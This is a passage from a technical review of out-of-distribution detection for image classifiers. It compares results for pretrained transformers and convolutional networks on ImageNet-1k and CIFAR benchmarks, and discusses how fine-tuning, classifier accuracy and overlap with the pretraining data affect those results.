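ImageNet-1k has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, and its standard outliers are all closer to the ID images than house numbers are to animals. Version 1.5 of the OpenOOD benchmark uses three far-OOD sets: iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species), OpenImages-O (a varied collection of photographs) and Textures. Other papers use the scene collections SUN and Places together with iNaturalist and Textures. ID images are the positive class in all the ImageNet-1k results below, so FPR95 is again the share of outliers missed.

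*MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the highest AUROC values. It uses BEiT, a vision transformer pretrained by masked image modelling, in which the model learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. The paper argues that a classifier can rely on shortcuts, whereas reconstruction forces a model to represent more of the image. For example, if pointed ears are enough to tell cats from dogs, a classifier may mistake a fox for a cat, but a model trained to reconstruct images must also represent the rest of the animal.

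For the detection score they chose ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, which in effect adds the "none of these" option that softmax lacks. ViM finds the main directions along which the ID features vary and measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them. This length, multiplied by a constant, becomes an extra logit v:

ViM(x) = exp(v) / [exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K) + exp(v)]

Suppose v is 5. An image with logits of 10, 0 and 0 gets a ViM score of about 0.007 and looks familiar. An image with weaker logits of 3, 0 and 0 gets a score of 0.87 and looks like an outlier.

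With ImageNet-1k as the ID set, MOODv2 reached an average AUROC of 95.7% and missed 20.2% of the outliers. These averages include ImageNet-O, whose images researchers selected because they fool detectors. On the three sets that OpenOOD counts as far, MOODv2 averaged an AUROC of 97.1% and missed 13.4% of the outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and the same four outlier sets, the AUROC was 99.98%. The difference in image size probably also made that test easier, since the outliers were large photographs and CIFAR-10 images are tiny.

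Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested what a pretrained model can do with no further training at all. They took frozen features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and applied the kNN score. On iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures they report an average AUROC of 92.67% and an FPR95 of 29.27%. (Their table of results by dataset averages to a slightly different 92.18% and 28.34%.)

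The same detector was run with only 100 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution set, which gives another measure of how much the number of classes matters.

| Outlier set | Missed with 100 ID classes | Missed with 1,000 ID classes |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Textures | 16.8% | 28.0% |
| SUN | 15.9% | 36.4% |
| Places | 18.5% | 43.3% |

The error rate roughly doubles on every set. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of large tasks to the more complex boundaries between ID and OOD images. There may be a simpler explanation for kNN, whose score ignores class labels and depends only on whether similar ID images exist. A thousand classes cover many more kinds of image, so an outlier is more likely to have close neighbours.

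Their own method groups related classes and trains a separate copy of the network's last block for each group. A small router selects which copy handles each image. Together with a new form of data augmentation, this lowered the average share of missed outliers to 17.0%.

### Why the Mahalanobis score works for some models and fails for others

Müller and Hein (2025) made the broadest comparison on ImageNet-1k in *Mahalanobis++*. They evaluated 44 public models and tried to find out why the Mahalanobis score works very well for some and poorly for others that classify equally accurately.

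The cause was the length of the feature vectors. If each class formed a Gaussian cloud in about a thousand dimensions, the feature vectors within a class would have nearly the same length, close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the feature variances and μ is the class mean. In SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got low abnormality scores whether or not they were outliers.

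Müller and Hein demonstrated this by multiplying the outliers' features by a constant. The detector caught every outlier when they doubled the features but accepted every outlier when they halved them. It even accepted vectors of all zeros.

A zero vector can look familiar because of how the Mahalanobis distance is defined. The average squared distance between the training images and their own class means always equals the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. The zero vector's squared distance from a class mean μ is μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which can easily be smaller. For example, with two features, a class mean of (1, 0.5) and variances of 1, the average squared distance is 2 for the training images and 1.25 for the zero vector, so the zero vector looks more typical of the class than most of the class's own images do.

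Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

f̂(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

The kNN score of Sun and colleagues already included this step. The step cut the share of missed far outliers from 22.7% to 13.3% for SwinV2-B and from 23.5% to 11.9% for the larger SwinV2-L. The average reduction over all 44 models was 6.1 points. A few models did worse, including a large ViT whose training recipe already gives its features nearly uniform lengths. Its share of missed far outliers rose from 10.7% to 11.8%.

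Among all 44 models, the transformer EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ had the best far-OOD result, missing 10.3% of outliers. ConvNeXtV2-L, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, missed 10.5%. EVA02-L missed 28.7% on the near-OOD sets, so the gap between near- and far-OOD detection has not closed on ImageNet-1k as it nearly did on CIFAR-10.

Müller and Hein also tested CIFAR-100, averaging results over six outlier sets that included both near and far outliers. A small ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k did best, missing 18.6% of outliers. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, missed 72.9% using the same detection score.

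These results cast doubt on the size of the 14.3-point gain that Li and colleagues report for MOODv2 over models with other kinds of pretraining. Those other models did surprisingly badly in their experiments. Their ordinary ViT-B/16 missed 74% of the far outliers with the Mahalanobis score, while four models of that architecture tested by Müller and Hein, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, missed between 13% and 39%. DINOv2's best AUROC on iNaturalist was also much lower in the MOODv2 experiments, at 80.3%, than the 97.7% reported by Zhao and colleagues. The two groups may not have tested the same network, because the MOODv2 paper describes all its models as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is not the dataset behind the public version of DINOv2. MOODv2's own scores seem sound, since they are similar to those of the better models in Müller and Hein's comparison.

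### Far outliers that remain difficult

An average over outlier sets hides large differences between them. The table gives the share of outliers missed with ImageNet-1k as the ID set. A dash means the paper did not use that set.

| Detector | iNaturalist | OpenImages-O | Textures | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT with ViM (Li and colleagues) | 1.8% | 13.6% | 24.7% | – | – |
| ConvNeXtV2-B with Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 26.5% | – | – |
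| SwinV2-B with Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein) | 1.6% | 9.7% | 28.7% | – | – |
| DINOv2 with kNN (Zhao and colleagues) | 5.7% | – | 28.0% | 36.4% | 43.3% |
| DINOv2 with trained experts (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.7% | – | 18.6% | 17.4% | 24.3% |

iNaturalist is almost solved. Textures is not, and four of the five detectors miss about a quarter of it. This reverses the picture from the CIFAR experiments of Fort and colleagues, where Textures was the easiest outlier set of all. Nothing about the textures has changed. ImageNet-1k simply covers far more of the visual world, including things that are mostly texture. Li and colleagues had to remove four categories, among them "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", because they coincide with ImageNet classes. Some of the remaining errors may also be due to test images that really do show an ID class.

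Scenes are probably difficult because photographs of places tend to contain objects, many of which belong to ImageNet classes. Models that use text do better on scenes. NegPrompt, a detector based on CLIP, missed 22.9% of SUN and 27.6% of Places in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, well below the figures for DINOv2 with kNN. It did worse on Textures, missing 35.2%.

Older convolutional networks can come close to pretrained transformers. In Müller and Hein's results for the three OpenOOD far sets, a standard ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k missed 32.2% of the outliers at best. A ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method missed 20.0% when combined with ASH, a score that removes many of the network's activations before computing the logits. This is nearly the same as the best result for DeiT3-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which missed 20.2%. The best pretrained models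 halve this error rate, but large-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee an advantage. The score also has to suit the network, since EVA02-L missed 88.2% of the far outliers with ASH.

### A benchmark designed to be harder

In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) conclude that the usual tests have become too easy for large pretrained models because they take ID images from one dataset and outliers from another. Almost any detector can tell two very different datasets apart, and if the datasets are similar, some "outliers" may belong to an ID class.

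The OODDB benchmark takes both ID and OOD classes from the same dataset. It randomly assigns half the classes to each group and repeats this three times. The datasets cover textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and common objects. For cars, for example, the detector gets reference images of 98 models and must recognise when a test image shows one of the other 98.

DINOv2 with frozen features and kNN had the highest average AUROC among the detectors without fine-tuning, but it was only 79.8%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it missed two thirds of the outliers. Fine-tuning on the ID classes raised the AUROC to 88.6%.

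A second group of tasks also changes the visual style. The reference images might be photographs, paintings and sketches, while all the test images are clip art. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar style doesn't help here, because the ID test images are as unfamiliar in style as the outliers. DINOv2, with the average features of each class as its reference, fell to 72.2%. CLIP reached 81.7% by comparing the test images with the names of the ID classes and ignoring the reference images.

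These are near-OOD tasks, some with a change of style added, so the low scores are little evidence of how well models detect far outliers. They show that a model can be excellent at rejecting house numbers and still be poor at detecting a new class within a familiar kind of image.

The claim that existing tests are saturated also needs qualification. Cappio Borlino and colleagues ran their detectors on the older ImageNet-1k benchmark, which uses iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as outliers. They regard this benchmark as far-OOD and unrealistically easy, but DINOv2 missed 31.6% of the outliers, with an AUROC of 92.5%. Zhao and colleagues found similar results a year later with a smaller version of the model.

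Far-OOD detection is close to perfect for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, textures and faces, and for ImageNet-1k against iNaturalist. CIFAR-100 against house numbers is borderline, because the best detectors reach an AUROC of around 98% but error rates vary widely with the detection score. On ImageNet-1k, OpenImages-O leaves some room for improvement. Textures, SUN and Places remain unsolved, since even the best detectors in the table miss between a sixth and a quarter of the outliers.

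## Does the gain come from the architecture, the pretraining or the fine-tuning?

The detectors of 2021 combined a transformer architecture, pretraining on a large labelled dataset and fine-tuning on the ID classes. Several groups have since varied these factors separately, though mostly on near outliers. Pretraining probably matters most. Self-attention is not necessary. Fine-tuning helps on CIFAR but often hurts on ImageNet-1k.

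### Architecture

Fort and colleagues compared five networks that all had the same kind of pretraining on ImageNet-21k, followed by full fine-tuning on CIFAR. Two were sizes of BiT (Big Transfer), a convolutional ResNet. Another, the MLP-Mixer, cuts an image into patches as a vision transformer does, but uses fully connected layers instead of self-attention to exchange information between patches. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

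| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller (convolutional) | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT, larger (convolutional) | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| ResNet-transformer hybrid | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |
| MLP-Mixer (no attention) | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |

The MLP-Mixer has no self-attention, yet it comes within about 0.2 points of ViT-B/16 on the Mahalanobis score. Koner and colleagues had attributed the success of their own transformer to self-attention.

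The convolutional networks do worse. The larger BiT classifies CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B/16 but scores 5.4 points lower on outlier detection. Fort and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining helps the transformer and the Mixer more than it helps BiT. The gap is even larger with MSP, so a poor match between BiT's features and the Mahalanobis score can't fully explain it.

Convolution as such doesn't seem to be the problem either. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k without fine-tuning them. They used linear probing, which keeps the features frozen and trains only a new classification layer. Their detection score was the energy score, a smoothed version of the maximum logit:

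Energy(x) = log [exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K)]

With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution set, the outliers came from NINCO. Its 5,879 images were checked by eye to confirm that none shows an ImageNet-1k class. The convolutional ConvNeXt-B reached an AUROC of 95.4%, the transformer ViT-L 95.2% and the ResNet-transformer hybrid 95.9%.

These are all near-OOD comparisons, so they can't show what drives far-OOD detection. Fort and colleagues ran their far-OOD tests only on the hybrid. The house numbers in SVHN would have been a poor test of architecture anyway, since SSD+ had already reached 98.2% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN with a convolutional network and no pretraining.

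Jouet, Duhart and colleagues (2023) did include SVHN in *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection*. They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/32 and a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the transformer was better with a variety of detection scores. But the transformer has about 87 million parameters and the ResNet about 11 million, so size may explain the difference. Müller and Hein's ImageNet-1k results are better evidence on far outliers. Their best transformer missed 10.3% of them and their best convolutional network missed 10.5%.

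### Labels in pretraining

Fort and colleagues also asked whether the pretraining needs labels. They fine-tuned a self-supervised DINO transformer on CIFAR-100 and compared it with ViT-B/16, which was pretrained with labels. DINO ended up less accurate, so they added a version of ViT-B/16 that they stopped fine-tuning early, at about DINO's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis AUROC against CIFAR-10 | MSP AUROC against CIFAR-10 |
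|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, no labels in pretraining | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |
| ViT-B/16, stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
| ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |

At equal accuracy, the model pretrained with labels scores 4.3 points higher than DINO with the Mahalanobis score and 7.6 points higher with MSP. DINO still exceeds 85%, the best result before pretrained transformers, so labels help but are not essential.

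A plausible reason why labels help is that training a network to name classes leads it to give images of the same class similar features, which makes the class clusters tight. The Mahalanobis score measures distance relative to the spread within classes, so an outlier between two clusters gets a more abnormal score when the clusters are tight. Suppose two classes have means at −5 and 5 on a single feature, and an outlier lies at 0. If the standard deviation within each class is 2.5, the outlier's squared distance is (5/2.5)² = 4, and about 5% of ordinary images lie at least that far from their class mean. If the standard deviation is 1, the squared distance is 25, and practically no ordinary images lie that far out.

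Fort and colleagues illustrate the effect with a two-dimensional projection of the features of sunflowers and turtles (ID) and automobiles (outliers). In a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, the clusters overlap and the automobiles get low abnormality scores. The pretrained transformer separates the classes before fine-tuning, but its abnormality scores don't yet distinguish the outliers well. After fine-tuning, the clusters are tight and the automobiles get high scores. The projection covers only three classes and two of the many feature dimensions, so it doesn't prove the explanation.

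The 4.3 points may also overstate the value of labels. Fort and colleagues describe their DINO model as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but they took it from the original DINO release, whose models Adaloglou and colleagues list as pretrained on ImageNet-1k. If that is right, the labelled model was pretrained on about 14 million images and DINO on only 1.28 million. Adaloglou and colleagues compared DINO with a labelled model when both were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, using frozen features and a nearest-neighbour score, and DINO did better on both CIFAR pairs. The advantage of labels therefore depends on the amount of data and on what happens after pretraining.

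### Masked image modelling

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim about pretraining in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection: Masked Image Modeling is All You Need*, the forerunner of MOODv2. They argue, as in MOODv2, that reconstruction leaves less room for shortcuts than classification does.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the masked model scored 96.5% against SVHN and 98.3% against CIFAR-10, while a transformer pretrained by classification scored 78.0% and 93.5%. The large gap on SVHN, the far outlier set, depends on that suspiciously low 78.0%. Fort and colleagues had reached 97.8% on the same pair with classification pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and Koner and colleagues had reached 98.3%. Compared with those results, the masked model is slightly worse on SVHN and about two points better on CIFAR-10, the near outlier set.

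After masked pretraining, Li and colleagues also trained the masked model to classify ImageNet-21k with labels, then fine-tuned it on the ID set. They report results without either later stage. All the AUROC values below use the Mahalanobis score.

| Training stages | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining only | 62.2% | 48.4% | 42.2% |
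| Masked, then labelled ImageNet-21k | 89.5% | 74.3% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then ID fine-tuning | 99.1% | 93.7% | 83.7% |
| All three | 99.8% | 96.5% | 98.3% |

Masked pretraining alone is no better than chance on CIFAR-100. The labelled stage adds 14.6 points on the near pair when ID fine-tuning follows, but only 2.8 on SVHN. Masked pretraining may be a good first stage, but it is clearly not enough for detection on its own.

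Later comparisons give mixed support. MOODv2 tested five models on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning them on it, using outlier sets of large photographs. With the ViM score, all five averaged between 99.6% and 99.98% AUROC, whether their pretraining was classification, contrastive learning or masked modelling. With scores based on logits alone, the same models ranged from 41% to 80%. On this easy task, the choice of score mattered far more than the kind of pretraining.

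Zhao and colleagues compared frozen models using ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution dataset. DINOv2 did best by a large margin, ahead of several CLIP models and of MAE, which is trained only to reconstruct masked images. DINOv2's training combines a masked-image task with an objective that makes features more distinctive, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this combination explains its success.

### Fine-tuning

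On CIFAR, there is strong evidence that fine-tuning contributes to the gain. It raises the score of Li and colleagues' masked and labelled model from 74.3% to 96.5% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Fort and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a classifier on the hybrid's features to recognise both the CIFAR-100 classes and the CIFAR-10 outlier classes. With one example image per outlier class, the AUROC was 98.7% if the hybrid had first been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and 88.7% if it had not. Without fine-tuning, the AUROC reached only 97.7% even with 100 examples per outlier class.

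On ImageNet-1k, Adaloglou and colleagues found the opposite. The table compares linear probing with fine-tuning for their three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Network | ImageNet-1k vs NINCO, frozen | ImageNet-1k vs NINCO, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, frozen | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 95.2% | 91.3% | 89.8% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-transformer hybrid | 95.9% | 92.9% | 89.2% | 96.2% |
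| ConvNeXt-B | 95.4% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 91.3% |

Fine-tuning made every network worse on ImageNet-1k. On CIFAR-100, it helped the two networks with transformer layers and slightly hurt the convolutional one, ConvNeXt-B. The frozen ConvNeXt-B was the best of the three on CIFAR-100, so it fell behind only after fine-tuning.

The CIFAR gains come partly from the detection score, which changes along with the fine-tuning. Adaloglou and colleagues used the Mahalanobis score for the networks fine-tuned on CIFAR and the energy score for everything else. Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned hybrid reached 92.1% with MSP, which, like the energy score, depends only on the logits. By that comparison, fine-tuning accounts for about three of the seven points gained, and the Mahalanobis score accounts for the rest.

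A similar problem affects their CLIP result. With ImageNet-1k as the ID set, linear probing of CLIP ViT-H beat fine-tuning by 7.3 points on average over five outlier sets. But they scored the probed model with energy and the fine-tuned one with MSP, which was the weakest score in their other tests of linear probing.

Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using the kNN score before and after fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k. They stress that performance declined on three of the four outlier sets. The table gives the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

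| Outlier set | Frozen DINOv2 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| SUN | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| Places | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| Textures | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Average | 29.3% | 28.3% |

Fine-tuning made little difference overall. Two of the three declines are only half a point, and Textures improves by more than seven points. On average, fine-tuning slightly lowers the share of missed outliers but also lowers the AUROC from 92.7% to 92.2%. The table also shows why the paper gives two averages for DINOv2 with kNN. According to the appendix, the lower average and the dataset figures behind it are for the fine-tuned model.

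The fine-tuning method also matters. Zhao and colleagues' expert model was also trained on ImageNet-1k, and it missed only 17.0%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and adjusted the blending according to how well the model already recognised each class. The feature vectors grew longer during training, and the detector missed 30.4%. When they added a penalty on this growth, it missed 23.9%.

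Fine-tuning probably has different effects on CIFAR and ImageNet-1k because the model has more left to learn on CIFAR. CIFAR images are tiny and look unlike the photographs used in pretraining, so adapting to them helps. A model pretrained on ImageNet-21k already represents photographs like ImageNet-1k's well, and further training on a thousand classes may make it lose distinctions that those classes don't require. Zhao and colleagues also blame a loss of generality. Some of the lost distinctions may concern the outliers themselves. ImageNet-O's images come from ImageNet-21k categories outside ImageNet-1k, which the frozen model had been trained to recognise, and fine-tuning lowered ViT-L's AUROC on them from 95.3% to 92.1%.

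### Does a more accurate classifier detect outliers better?

Adaloglou and colleagues found that CLIP models with higher classification accuracy were also better at detection. They tested 25 pretrained models with frozen features on four near-OOD benchmarks. They classified each test image by its 20 nearest training images and used its similarity to the single nearest one for detection. Among the CLIP models, accuracy explained at least 92% of the variation in AUROC on every benchmark in a linear fit (R² ≥ 0.92). On the CIFAR benchmarks, the link was weaker for models pretrained on ImageNet, with an R² of 0.82 compared with 0.95 for CLIP.

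This doesn't show that accuracy causes good detection. The more accurate CLIP models also tend to be larger, and some were pretrained on more data. Both measurements use nearest neighbours in the same features, so features that group similar images well will improve both.

For some scores there is a direct connection. The AUROC is an average over ID images, so one can split it into a part for correctly classified images and a part for misclassified ones. If a is the classifier's accuracy,

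AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified)

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. With MSP, the average was 90.7% for correctly classified images and 67.7% for misclassified ones, which tend to get low confidence, as outliers do. If these two values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would raise the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 86.1%. With the kNN score, the two values are five points apart, so the same increase in accuracy would add about 0.2 points. With Gram matrices, they are equal, so there would be no gain.

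Other consequences of training can easily outweigh an effect this small. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) compares two public versions of the same ResNet-50. The newer version is about 4 points more accurate on ImageNet-1k, but its AUROC, averaged over near and far outliers, is 12 points lower.

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks on 200 ImageNet classes and added one ingredient of the newer training recipe at a time. Longer training and alterations of the images alone had little effect. Detection got worse with mixup and with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others. Both techniques discourage large logits and lower the maximum logit more for ID images than for outliers. For example, if an ID image's maximum logit falls by 40%, from 10 to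 6, and an outlier's falls by 20%, from 8 to 6.4, the detector ranks the two in the wrong order.

The features were harmed much less. With the kNN score, none of the ingredients changed the AUROC by more than about a point. Xiong and colleagues also reversed much of the damage by retraining only the final layer without the two techniques, and accuracy stayed high.

Krumpl and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, testing 56 ResNet-50 models with 21 detectors on eight outlier sets. The models were all trained on ImageNet-1k but with different recipes, and the sets ranged from near outliers through far ones to handwritten digits and artificial images. Up to the standard model's accuracy of 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relationship). Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, a very slight decline.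 Most of the low-accuracy models had been trained to resist deliberately manipulated images, so the initial rise may reflect that kind of training more than accuracy.

The pattern was similar for near and far outliers, but its strength depended on the detector. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of outlier and 21% to the combination of model and detector. The model and the detector each accounted for far less on their own.

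These results are compatible with the close link for CLIP. Krumpl and colleagues held the architecture and training data fixed, so their models could gain accuracy only through the training recipe. The CLIP models differed in size and pretraining data, which can improve the features for both tasks. Higher accuracy is therefore a promising sign when it comes from better features, but not when it comes from techniques that only reshape the logits.

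## How could pretraining data that covers the outliers raise the score?

If pretraining accounts for most of the gain in outlier detection, this may be because the pretraining data already includes the test outliers. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues raise this objection in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Vision transformers are usually pretrained on very large datasets such as ImageNet-22k (essentially the same as ImageNet-21k), which, they note, overlap heavily with the usual training and test sets. The outliers are then not new to the model, and the benchmark in effect measures "how much does it remember from pretraining".

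### How memory could pass for novelty detection

A benchmark withholds some classes from the classifier to imitate inputs that nobody planned for. This works for a network trained only on CIFAR-100, which never learned to recognize automobiles, but not for one that was pretrained on labelled examples of them in ImageNet-21k.

Labelled pretraining pushes the features of automobiles together and away from those of other vehicles. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 rearranges the features, but much of this separation may survive. An automobile would then lie far from every CIFAR-100 class mean and get a high Mahalanobis score. This would look like detection of something new, but the network would already have learned to tell automobiles from pickup trucks and tractors during pretraining. An object missing from the pretraining data would have no separate cluster of features, and its features might overlap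 with those of an ID class. A test can't show whether this happens if all its outliers are covered by the pretraining data.

Pretraining on data that resembles the outliers doesn't necessarily help detect them, though. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) treats detecting such outliers as a separate problem, in which success depends on the pretraining method.

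### A test with digits

As a remedy, Salehi and colleagues propose evaluating vision transformers on datasets that do not overlap with the pretraining data. They tried this with the digits of SVHN and MNIST, using six randomly chosen digits as the known classes and the other four as outliers. They compared a pretrained ViT-B/16, using MSP as its score, with three methods trained from scratch: plain MSP; OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" option to the softmax; and CROSR, which combines this option with a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The AUROC values are averages over five runs.

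| Detector | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, from scratch | 88.6% | 97.8% |
| OpenMax, from scratch | 89.4% | 98.1% |
| CROSR, from scratch | 89.9% | 99.1% |
| Pretrained ViT-B/16 with MSP | 82.2% | 94.9% |

The transformer came last on both datasets, as expected if its advantage elsewhere came from having seen the outliers. But the test is weak evidence for that explanation. It included no transformer trained from scratch, so the architecture or the training recipe could also explain the result. The survey also doesn't report how accurately the transformer classified the six known digits. Telling an unknown 7 from a known 1 is also near-OOD detection, as Salehi and colleagues acknowledge.

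Their choice of datasets also limits the objection. If SVHN's images of house numbers lie outside ImageNet-21k, overlap can't explain why Fort and colleagues' transformer scored 97.8% and 99.6% when those images were the far outliers for the two CIFAR tasks. SSD+ had matched those scores without pretraining. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the near-OOD results, such as CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the outliers are animals and vehicles.

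### Four kinds of overlap

"Overlap" can mean several things, and they differ in how much they could help a detector:

- Image overlap means that the pretraining data contain the test images themselves or near-duplicates of them.
- Class overlap means that they contain other pictures of the same kinds of things.
- Domain overlap means that they contain pictures with a similar general look, such as ordinary photographs from the web, whatever these show.
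- Name overlap means that captions have taught the model which words describe the outliers. It affects models trained with text, such as CLIP.

The table lists outlier sets for which each kind is documented or, from the contents of the datasets, very likely.

| Kind of overlap | With ImageNet-21k | With CLIP's image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 7% of CIFAR-10, 9% of CIFAR-100, ImageNet-O | At most about 5% of CIFAR-100, none found for MNIST |
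| Class | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ImageNet-O | Most sets of everyday photographs |
| Domain | Most photographic sets, but not MNIST | Most photographic sets, but not MNIST |
| Name | Does not apply | CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA |

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that ImageNet-21k contains near-duplicates of 687 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 890 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. Removing those images from the test sets lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.2% to 90.7% on CIFAR-100.

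These counts also limit how much duplicates can have raised the AUROC. Let a be the share of ID test images with duplicates and b the share of outliers with duplicates. A fraction q = (1 − a)(1 − b) of all outlier-ID pairs then contains no duplicate. In the most extreme case, the detector orders every other pair correctly, and the AUROC on the clean pairs is

AUROC(clean) = [AUROC − (1 − q)] / q

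For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a is 0.089 and b is 0.069, so q is about 0.85. Fort and colleagues' 96.2% would fall to 95.6% at worst, so duplicates in the test sets can account for at most 0.7 points of their 11-point improvement.

The counts are approximate. For the smaller ImageNet-1k training set, *Big Transfer (BiT)* reports 82 and 136 duplicates, while *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports 137 and 229, about 1.7 times as many. Even if the ImageNet-21k counts were too low by the same factor, the limit would rise only to about 1.2 points. The network in the 2018 paper was also more accurate on duplicates, classifying 95.6% of the duplicated CIFAR-100 images correctly and 87.5% of the others, but there were too few duplicates to raise its overall accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

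ImageNet-O is an exception because its images come from ImageNet-22k, so a model pretrained on that dataset may have trained on these very images, with their correct labels. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) warn that familiarity with similar images may inflate a pretrained model's detection scores on a newer set, ImageNet-OOD, whose 31,807 images come from 637 ImageNet-21k classes.

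The Species dataset, which Salehi and colleagues recommend as a first step, is an outlier set designed to avoid class overlap. Its organisms fall outside ImageNet-21k's categories, but the domains presumably still overlap because ImageNet-21k has many other photographs of plants and animals.

For CLIP, the overlap is harder to establish because its training data are not public. Its developers searched the data for duplicates of images from 35 test datasets. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a median overlap of 2.2%, and the largest gain in accuracy detected was 0.6 points. The developers say they couldn't check how many duplicates the search missed among 400 million images.

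Researchers outside the CLIP team disagree about what its search for duplicates shows. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) cites a 5% overlap with CIFAR-100 that improves CLIP's performance. But CLIP's developers warn that many of these matches were false alarms, because small, blurry images of birds and planes look alike. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the developers' whole analysis as not rigorous. Its own check, on a public collection that partly overlaps with CLIP's data, found images similar to those in test sets of natural photographs. This is evidence of domain overlap, which a search for duplicates would mostly miss.

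Country211, a test in which a model names the country where a photograph was taken, shows why overlap in names needs separate treatment from overlap in images. CLIP's training data contained duplicates of 21.5% of the test's images, the most for any dataset, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The developers found that the duplicates' captions often didn't mention the location. CLIP did, however, learn to name celebrities from web images and their text alone. In one test, it picked the right name out of 100 for 59% of the CelebA photographs.

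### What open knowledge of the outliers is worth

Pretraining data that covers the outliers helps a model detect them, but the help is hidden. Fort and colleagues gave models such help openly, in two ways, to see how large the effect could be.

The first was few-shot outlier exposure, the experiment in which a simple classifier on the transformer's features learns the K ID classes together with the outlier classes, from a few labelled images of each outlier class. The classifier's confidence that an image x is in-distribution is the total probability of the ID classes:

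p(in | x) = p(1 | x) + … + p(K | x)

An outlier with ID logits of 3, 0 and 0 has an MSP of 0.91 when the classifier has only these three classes, so it looks in-distribution. If the classifier also has an output for the outlier's own class, detecting the outlier becomes ordinary classification. With a logit of 6 for that class, p(in | x) is only 0.05.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and one image from each CIFAR-10 class as the outliers, the training data consist of 50,000 ID images and ten outliers. Fort and colleagues repeated each outlier 500 times so that every class counted equally. The table shows the AUROC for the transformer fine-tuned on the ID set. The first row is the ordinary Mahalanobis result without outliers.

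| Images per outlier class | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 99.5% |

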